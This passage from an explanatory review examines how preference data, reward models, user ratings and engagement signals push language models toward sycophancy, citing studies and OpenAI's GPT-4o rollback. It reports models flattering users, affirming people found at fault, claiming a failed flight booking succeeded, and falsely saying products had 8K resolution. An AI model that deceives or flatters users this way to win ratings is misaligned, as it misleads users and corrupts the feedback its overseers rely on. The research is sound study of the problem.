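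Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers, the model adopted users' wrong guesses less often and was less likely to go along with a user who credited a poem to the wrong poet. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to accept such misattributions and to praise an argument because the user liked it.

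In 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, studied the same question with three datasets and a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim was valid. HH-RLHF is the same Anthropic data as before, Chatbot Arena has votes from visitors to the comparison site, and Community Alignment has choices by annotators in five countries. The margins below are the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

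| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

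Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, it won by more when agreement was appropriate than when the user had misjudged a moral or personal matter. The pattern was reversed in Chatbot Arena, where voters judged answers to their own requests. They favored agreement most when their claims about right and wrong, or about other people, were invalid. This result may rest on few pairs, since the published comparison includes any category with more than 100 pairs.

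Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple explanation that annotators generally like flattery and models learn it from them. That seems right, but training on the labels could still be harmful, because reward models can exaggerate a small preference, as they did with length.

### How reward models score agreement and correction

Shapira and colleagues directly measured how reward models score answers that agree with the user. In some of their prompts, the user asks a factual question, such as whether muscle can turn into fat, and adds a mistaken guess: "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user objects to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models then scored all 128 answers.

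The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and was slightly higher when the user objected to an earlier answer.

On the other 60% to 70% of prompts, correction scored higher on average, so optimizing against these reward models should usually make agreement with the user's mistake rarer on those prompts. The 30% to 40% figure is a share of prompts, so it doesn't mean that a chat model trained this way would agree with 30% to 40% of mistakes.

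The number is best treated as approximate. The two instructions may have changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or sentiment. A reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would then appear to favor agreement. Some questions also contain no mistake worth correcting, such as one in which the user asks the chat model for its favorite color and guesses blue. The published prompt templates also include one in which the user guesses the correct answer. If the number includes those prompts, it counts some cases where agreement was the right response.

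Shapira and colleagues next tested whether the score difference predicts behavior. They divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction had the higher average score. They then used best-of-N selection, which picks the highest-scoring of N answers, on a different chat model, which had received only supervised fine-tuning and was not told to agree or correct. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

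The covariance formula predicts this result, and the same reward model both divided the prompts and selected the answers. But the result wasn't guaranteed, because the answers used to divide the prompts came from other models given artificial instructions. The result suggests that a developer can find the prompts at risk by scoring prepared answers before training.

A version of the chat model that had gone through reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. That is a little puzzling if correcting the user scores higher on most of them. On the minority where it doesn't, the score differences may have been larger, or the starting model may have been less certain of the facts, so optimization could change those answers more. Its developers may also have used a reward model with different preferences.

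#### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the score of any answer that accepts a false premise. The smallest penalty that stops RLHF from increasing agreement is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if that is negative. Here m₁ is the average of e^(β·s) over the starting model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. Suppose the starting model accepts a certain mistake 30% of the time, β is 1, and m₁ is twice m₀. Ordinary RLHF would raise the rate to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7) = 46%. A penalty of ln 2 = 0.69 keeps it at 30%. The paper proves that, among all the ways to prevent an increase, this one changes the result of RLHF least.

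Most of the difficulty is that the developer needs to know which premises are false and which answers accept them. An answer can accept a premise without saying so, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with the penalty. The penalty also only holds sycophancy at its level before preference training, so it matters how high that level was.

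### Does sycophancy begin before preference training?

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether models learn to agree with users in pretraining or in later training. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. Others found almost no sycophancy in OpenAI's base models and a lot in the versions trained to follow instructions.

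Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that much of the disagreement comes from using one name for two behaviors. They tested 13 saved versions of models from five families, taken at stages from the base model to the release. Most had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The questions were multiple choice, so they could read the probability of each option directly.

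They also separated how firmly a model holds an answer from how far a suggestion moves it. The lead is the log-odds of the model's own answer over the suggested one, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. An answer changes to the suggested one only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A push of 3 overturns a lead of 2 but not a lead of 6, so a model can look more resistant to users when it has only become more confident in all its answers. Post-training, the stages after pretraining, multiplied the lead by somewhere between two and twenty, while accuracy usually rose by only a few points.

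Every base model already responded to the suggestion when it came before the question. They shifted their answers more when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Across ten such comparisons in several model families and datasets, the difference had the same direction before and after post-training in 196 of 200 cases.

Some of this may not be deference, because mentioning an option makes a language model more likely to pick it. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, but it produced between half and all of the professor's effect. It is also sensible for a model to give extra weight to an expert when it is unsure of the answer.

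The result was different when the objection came *after* the model had answered. Yao and colleagues replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which offers no reason to change. The base models mostly kept their answers, though they changed some that they held loosely. The released models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones.

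Naming an alternative answer was even more effective. On questions they could answer correctly, post-trained models followed "I think the answer is X" 12% to 52% of the time when it came before the question, and 61% to 100% of the time when it came as a reply. Most models changed firm answers almost as often as doubtful ones. Qwen2.5 Instruct was the main exception, keeping about three-quarters of its firmest answers.

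It's unclear whether preference training causes even this. In Tülu 3, the open model family described by Lambert, the version with only supervised fine-tuning gave in to users' objections most often, and preference training reduced the problem. In OLMo-2, another open family, giving in became more common at every stage of training. One possible explanation for the Tülu result is that the demonstrations used in fine-tuning often show assistants politely accepting corrections, because users who object are often right. Yao and colleagues didn't test which part of the training data was responsible.

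One weakness of their design is that a base model that has just written "B" may write it again because language models tend to repeat earlier text, so the repeated answer may not show resistance to the user. Repetition can't fully explain the results, though, since the Llama base model switched about half the time when the user named an alternative. Other results conflict with theirs. Yao and colleagues report that one group found small base models abandon about half their answers under a bare challenge, and that another found the tendency to give way grows mainly during preference training. None of this work covers models that reason before answering, as most leading models now do.

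Developers can also add sycophancy without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that might lead an AI judge to reward agreement, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained a small Llama model with rubrics that emphasized these values and, for comparison, with rubrics that played them down. After 1,000 steps, the model trained with the first set of rubrics agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. That is a small effect for values chosen because they might encourage agreement, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

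Putting a description of the user directly before the request had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. Earlier conversation also raised it, even when the conversation was someone else's, while a long stretch of neutral analysis lowered it slightly. A chat model with a memory of its user may therefore agree more than the same model did in the developer's tests.

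### Advice about personal conflicts

Someone can check a factual mistake by looking up the answer. That is harder when a user describes a quarrel and asks whether they were right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) studied this kind of advice in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama 3.

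The paper's headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than people did. The 49% is almost certainly a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the paper reports how far the models exceeded that baseline, an average of 48 points. On posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases and the forum in 0%, so a ratio can't be calculated. On statements describing deceptive, illegal or otherwise harmful acts, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is 48.7, which rounds to the reported 49.

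On general advice, then, the models endorsed the user's action about 87% of the time, where a ratio would have given 58%. The 87% covers only answers that explicitly took a side. The typical model gave about 885 such answers to the 3,027 requests, so explicit endorsements made up roughly a quarter of all its answers.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where the forum had found them at fault, and read a reply that either affirmed them or didn't. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chat model over eight turns. The table shows how ratings differed between people who got affirming replies and those who didn't.

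| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varied tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, varied source | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Repair meant apologizing, taking the initiative to improve things, or changing one's own behavior. In the live chat, the differences on 7-point scales were about 1 point for feeling right and half a point for repair. These effects did not differ significantly by whether the tone was warm or neutral, or by whether people were told the reply came from an AI or a person.

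People nonetheless liked the affirming model better. They trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), they rated its answers about 9% higher, both for imagined conflicts and in the live chat. A developer who used those ratings as preference labels would train the model to affirm users.

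The evidence that affirmation was against the users' interest is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The imagined disputes at least came with a verdict that the person was at fault. For the live chat, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The study also compared a model that affirmed people with one that didn't, and had no group that got no advice, so part of the difference could come from the second model making people doubt themselves. Finally, participants reported what they intended to do, which isn't always what people do.

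The earlier version of the paper reports that the affirming model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. A user who wants to be told they were right still needs that information to decide what to do next, and can't easily notice that it is missing.

Longer use of an AI that agrees with the user may do harm that a rating of one conversation doesn't capture. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*) found that sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. They ran five preregistered studies, one of which lasted three weeks, with 3,075 participants and 12,766 conversations.

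According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a group there led by Sinan Aral doubts that the case against sycophancy is complete and is testing how people respond to different levels of it. This is worth testing because Cheng and colleagues compared models that affirmed users with models that didn't, and the best amount of support for someone in a quarrel might lie in between.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

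In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered and agreed with users too much. OpenAI published a short account on April 29 and a longer one on May 2, which together describe how it came to release a model it didn't want despite having experienced testers and plenty of data.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought each change looked beneficial on its own. It later judged that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers.

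It's easy to see how a useful signal could do this. Suppose the main reward model scores a correction 1 point above an agreeing answer, while a model of thumbs-up ratings scores the agreeing answer 2 points higher. If the combined reward gives the ratings a weight of w and the main model a weight of 1 − w, the correction leads by

(1 − w) × 1 − w × 2 = 1 − 3w

At a weight of 0.2, the correction still scores 0.4 points higher than the answer that agrees with the user, but at a weight of 0.4 it scores 0.2 points lower. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI didn't publish its weights, but they show why a modest change in the mixture can change which answer scores higher.

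OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good, and the small share of users who received it in a trial appeared to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the testers hadn't specifically flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for it. The company gave the favorable results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

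The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem. People tend to like sycophantic answers, so a trial that measures whether people like the answers will count sycophancy as an improvement. Only the testers' doubts didn't depend on that measure. Still, the decision is easier to criticize afterward. Testers probably find something slightly off about many updates, and a company that stopped for every such remark would release very little.

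The update had reached all users by April 25. Over the following days, people posted examples of the model praising poor ideas, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On the night of April 27 the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. It began restoring the previous version the next day, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

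In the first account, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. In the second, it promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good.

The episode is good evidence that post-training can make a widely used model much more sycophantic in a single update, whatever the base model contributed. It is weaker evidence that thumbs-up ratings in particular were responsible, because OpenAI changed several things at once and withdrew them all at once. In its second account, OpenAI said that memory made the problem worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without them and compare the two models on requests with false premises.

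## Ratings given before the consequences are known

In 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training. Like most feedback used in training, these ratings record what someone thinks of an answer soon after reading it. Whether the answer helped may depend on what the user does next and how that turns out.

| Request | What the user knows when rating the answer | When the result appears |
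|---|---|---|
| Fix a program that crashes | Whether it runs now | Usually within minutes |
| Choose a television | Whether the advice sounds sensible | When the television arrives |
| Explain a rash | Whether the explanation seems plausible | Days or weeks later, when it clears up or gets worse |
| Decide whether to confront a partner | Whether the advice feels right | Over weeks or months |

Users can run a program before rating the answer, so the rating can reflect the result that matters most, though a security flaw might still appear months later. But users rate relationship advice before they see its consequences, and may never return to change the rating. Even afterward, they can't easily tell whether the advice helped, because they don't know what would have happened without it.

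Early ratings would still be useful if the answers that sounded best usually turned out best, but they become misleading when an answer can raise the user's expectations without improving the outcome.

### Expected and actual benefit

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe the problem mathematically. They define the user's benefit as a sum over the period after the conversation:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

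Each r is how well off the user is at one point in time, and γ sets how much later times count. An early rating depends on the *foresight value*, which is the average of U under the user's beliefs after reading the answer. The *hindsight value* is the average of U over outcomes drawn from a separate model of the world that the answer can't influence.

In one of their examples, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution. A purchase that meets the requirement at the lowest available price is worth 1, one that doesn't meet it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. Suppose a television has a 20% chance of being 8K. Buying it is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average, so a well-informed customer buys nothing and gets 0. If the assistant makes the customer 90% sure that it is 8K, the customer expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and buys it, but still gets −0.6 on average.

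The customer gives the misleading answer the higher rating before delivery, but should prefer the honest one after delivery. The assistant could also have earned a high early rating by finding a television that really is 8K, but if the shop doesn't have one, only a false claim will earn that rating.

A rater with time to read the specifications could catch this error before the purchase, but no rater could check in advance how a partner will react to being confronted.

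### Thumbs-up ratings on Claude.ai

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Claude models classified the conversations so that people didn't have to read them. The models checked for signs that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions and actions.

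Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any of the three problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about society and culture and of those about health and wellness. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of use. The risk was highest on personal topics, where results often come late and are hard to judge.

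In many of these conversations, the model confirmed a user's theory about what someone else was thinking, or wrote complete messages that the user apparently sent unchanged. Some users sent such messages to partners or relatives and later came back to express regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found evidence that users had acted out of line with their values in 0.018% of conversations. That is probably an underestimate, since people who regret a message have little reason to tell the chat model.

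Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when users had adopted false beliefs, usually without realizing it, but well below average when they had acted against their own values.

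One would expect that difference if ratings fall only after users notice a bad result. But the method itself partly produces the difference, because the classifier often identified such actions by the regret users expressed.

The high ratings don't show that users would have liked more careful answers less. Sharma and colleagues had no alternative answers to the same requests to compare. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, so a user might have liked the useful replies and barely noticed the risky one. The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, which makes it less likely that the ratings only look high because the average includes many coding conversations, where users quickly give failed programs a thumbs-down.

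The rates are rough. More than 95% of the classifier's severity ratings were within one level of a person's rating, but there were only four levels. Severe cases are also so rare that if the classifier wrongly reported severe distortion of beliefs in one conversation in 2,000, two-thirds of the severe cases it reported would be mistakes.

Some users may also want to defer. Someone who dreads writing condolence letters may gladly send one that Claude wrote and never regret it. Sharma and colleagues' classifier flags conversations for potential harm, and they don't treat deference as harmful in itself, so some flagged conversations may have served their users well. Given the earlier problem of who judges a user's interest, the best way to find out would be to ask these users later.

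#### A test of a preference model

High user ratings matter more if the reward model used in training shares the users' preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's reward models. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that might lead an AI model to take over a user's judgment, and kept the 360 that most often did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and the researchers selected the answers the reward model scored highest.

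Selecting more strongly by score did not reduce the share of problematic answers, and increased it little, if at all. The covariance formula implies that these answers scored about the same as the others on average. This result is more reassuring than the one for thumbs-up ratings, but it means that optimizing against this preference model wouldn't remove the behavior.

The test used artificial requests, and the AI judge that identified problematic answers was unreliable. It sometimes classified the same advice differently when the answer added a phrase such as "but you know best". Errors like this could hide a real preference in either direction.

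### Asking again two days later

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate the same conversation twice. Eight people installed a browser extension that detected conversations with a chat model about subjects such as shopping, travel and homework, and prompted them for a rating. When a user later opened an email that seemed related, such as a booking confirmation, the extension prompted them to say whether they would rate the conversation differently.

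Over two weeks the extension recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart.

| What participants rated | Rating rose | Rating fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | Above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | Above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

Only the fall in trust was statistically significant. The fall in clarity wasn't, even though 29 ratings fell and none rose, probably because the test compared participants rather than conversations. With the usual approximation, this test gives a p-value of 0.068 when exactly four people change their ratings, all in the same direction. Comparing participants would be a sensible way to analyze repeated ratings from the same people, but it leaves very little data. The result for trust would also lose its significance after a standard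 correction for testing five measures.

The interviews reveal more about why people changed their minds. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another followed a recipe that had looked fine, but needed a YouTube video to understand it and got less food than expected. (The participant hadn't rated that conversation through the extension.) Some ratings rose, as when a participant discussed a school project with the model, then read several papers and decided that its answer had been more accurate than it first seemed.

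A later rating isn't necessarily a better one. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight bias may explain some of the changes, since people who know how something turned out tend to think they should have predicted it. Being asked repeatedly may also make people more critical, and one participant said the surveys made them warier of the chat model's praise. The extension also didn't record what had actually happened, and an email on the same subject was only a sign that the user might have acted. Of the recorded conversations, 69% concerned homework or other assignments.

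Early ratings mislead training when the answer that looked better at first turns out worse. Even a large, reliable fall in ratings wouldn't show that this had happened. If trust in every answer fell by half a point after two days, people would still prefer the same answers, and the labels wouldn't change. Gebreegziabher and colleagues had no second answer to compare, so they couldn't test whether preferences reversed.

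### Training on simulated users

Simulations can supply the missing comparison, because researchers control both the answers and the consequences. In an early example, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The model had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all the test situations.

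In one situation, a user asked the model to book a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. A real customer would have found out later, perhaps at the airport. The model also learned to discourage some people from traveling, for instance by mentioning bad weather.

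Williams and colleagues list short-sighted ratings, which they call "myopia", among the reasons user feedback can reward harm. Users may also enjoy having their views confirmed, fail to see what the model did, or deliberately encourage bad behavior.

In conversations resembling therapy, the model learned to encourage harmful habits even when only 2% of users rewarded this, while still giving the others suitable advice. Tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change. The setup made the users who rewarded harmful advice easier to recognize than they might be in practice, because the background descriptions given to the model implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on it. The researchers consider their simulated feedback plausible for a small minority of users, but don't claim that it is typical.

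Another experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that waiting to collect ratings until the user has acted may not be enough. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and rated the model's later answers more highly. Because these ratings came before the harm, the model learned to encourage users to try it. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, but the same could happen with an expensive purchase that pleases the buyer until the bills arrive.

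#### Showing raters an outcome

Liang and colleagues tested whether ratings given after the outcome would improve training. In their simulated shop, a chat model had access to the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer, chose one product or none, and rated the service.

When simulated customers gave ratings straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose steadily during training while their actual benefit fell below zero. In one example, the trained model claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The researchers then showed the simulated customers how the purchase had turned out before asking for the rating. Satisfaction and benefit rose together, and the model admitted that none of the televisions had 8K. Results were similar for restaurant recommendations and course advice. In an online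 study with real people, the model trained on these later ratings improved both their outcomes and satisfaction.

Simulating outcomes avoids waiting weeks for real ones or exposing people to bad advice. It can also reduce the influence of luck. A good restaurant may have a bad night, but it would still score well on average over many simulated visits.

Even an imperfect simulator can remove the incentive to mislead if it isn't given the conversation, because the chat model's praise for a product then can't improve the simulated outcome. The simulator's mistakes still affect the labels, though. Looking up whether a television has 8K resolution is easy, but to evaluate relationship advice, a language model would have to predict how a particular partner will react, and it might make the same mistakes about people as the chat model. Training could then produce advice that works only in the simulation.

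### User signals in a commercial product

Companies with millions of users can also learn what happened after an answer by observing whether people react to it, keep talking or come back. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used such signals to develop chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained its main reward model on annotators' judgments of which answer was more engaging. It trained other models to predict user signals, such as whether someone would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

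In a small study, these two signals correlated highly with the main reward model. They gave similar results when comparing versions of the chat model, and their scores rose from version 7 to version 12. This suggests that users and annotators liked many of the same things, at least in comparisons between whole versions.

Nie and colleagues nonetheless found the signals unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, because of several biases:

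- Users often skipped the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, which explains the preference for long answers mentioned earlier.
- They often gave it at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common, so the model learned to favor flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed between uses such as romantic role play and image generation, so the model could predict a rating from the type of conversation without judging the answer.
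- The prediction models relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

The first two biases are problems of timing. The other two are cases of a model predicting the rating correctly for the wrong reason.

Meta therefore used the predicted signals only as additional scores when choosing answers for the next version to imitate. This limits how far the chat model can exploit errors in the signals, but it doesn't remove the biases.

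#### Version 12

The main reward model could also mislead. Meta measured how often the reward model scored each new version's answers higher than the previous version's. Version 12 won 70.7% of these comparisons on requests from users, above the 50% to 65% usual for successful versions, but only 43.7% on requests from Meta's internal testers.

Meta then compared the versions in a week-long trial with randomly chosen users. *Engagement depth*, the amount of activity per active user, fell by 2.9%. The share of days on which people used the product hardly changed (+0.05%). The previous version had raised engagement depth by 18.2%.

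Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to training too hard against the reward model, which pushed the chat model toward answers the reward model couldn't score reliably. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. Later versions that kept to this limit raised engagement again. This is sensible, but the threshold is based largely on one failed version.

The predicted user signals wouldn't have given a clear warning, since their upward trend included version 12. Only the trial measured what people did, and a model trained to predict whether people will continue a conversation can become less reliable once the chat model's answers change.

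### Engagement and the user's interest

Even an accurate measure of engagement isn't a measure of benefit. Nie and colleagues use two measures:

breadth = average share of periods in which a user is active

depth = total activity / number of users with any activity

Suppose one person uses a chat character to rehearse a difficult conversation with her sister, then has the conversation and stops using the character. A second person goes over the same quarrel with the character every night. The second person adds more to both measures, although the first probably got more help. A third person might chat every night because it is fun, which is a good reason to use an entertainment product. The second and third users would score the same on both measures.

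Depth can also rise when people leave. If four users send 2, 2, 10 and 10 messages, depth is 6. If an update drives away the first two, depth rises to 10, although nobody is using the product more. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both.

Increasing engagement can be compatible with following instructions. Over the early versions of Meta's models, the rate at which characters broke their instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. People probably enjoy talking to a character more when it keeps to its role, so following instructions and pleasing people go together here too. But Meta set out to increase engagement, and a week-long trial is too short to show whether people are glad months later that they spent more time with the product.

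### What users say when they come back

Users who return to a conversation often explain what went wrong, which is more useful than knowing only that they returned. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how much such comments help by asking language models to revise answers from real conversations, with and without seeing the user's complaint or correction.

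A larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. A smaller model fixed it in 53% and 26%. An AI judge counted a problem as fixed if the revision dealt with the user's complaint, which biases the comparison toward revisions made with the feedback. On real conversations, the judge also agreed poorly with a person (kappa 0.24).

A second experiment is more reliable. The researchers put known errors into good answers, and the judge agreed well with people about whether a revision had fixed them (kappa 0.81). Feedback that explained the error, pointed it out, or said only that the answer was wrong raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the smaller one's from 42.7% to 77.9%.

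An AI judge often failed to recognize the improvement when it compared two revisions without seeing the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. With real conversations, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. With the planted errors, the rates were 54.6% for the larger model and 80.9% for the smaller one.

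A developer could therefore train successfully on useful feedback and then conclude from an AI judge's ratings that the training had made the answers worse. Showing the judge what the user said should help with problems the user has already noticed.

The researchers also removed about half of the comments, such as a request that a pasta recipe be vegan, because they applied only to the person who made them. This makes sense for finding errors that matter to everyone, but the vegan request may have been the best available evidence of what would help that user.
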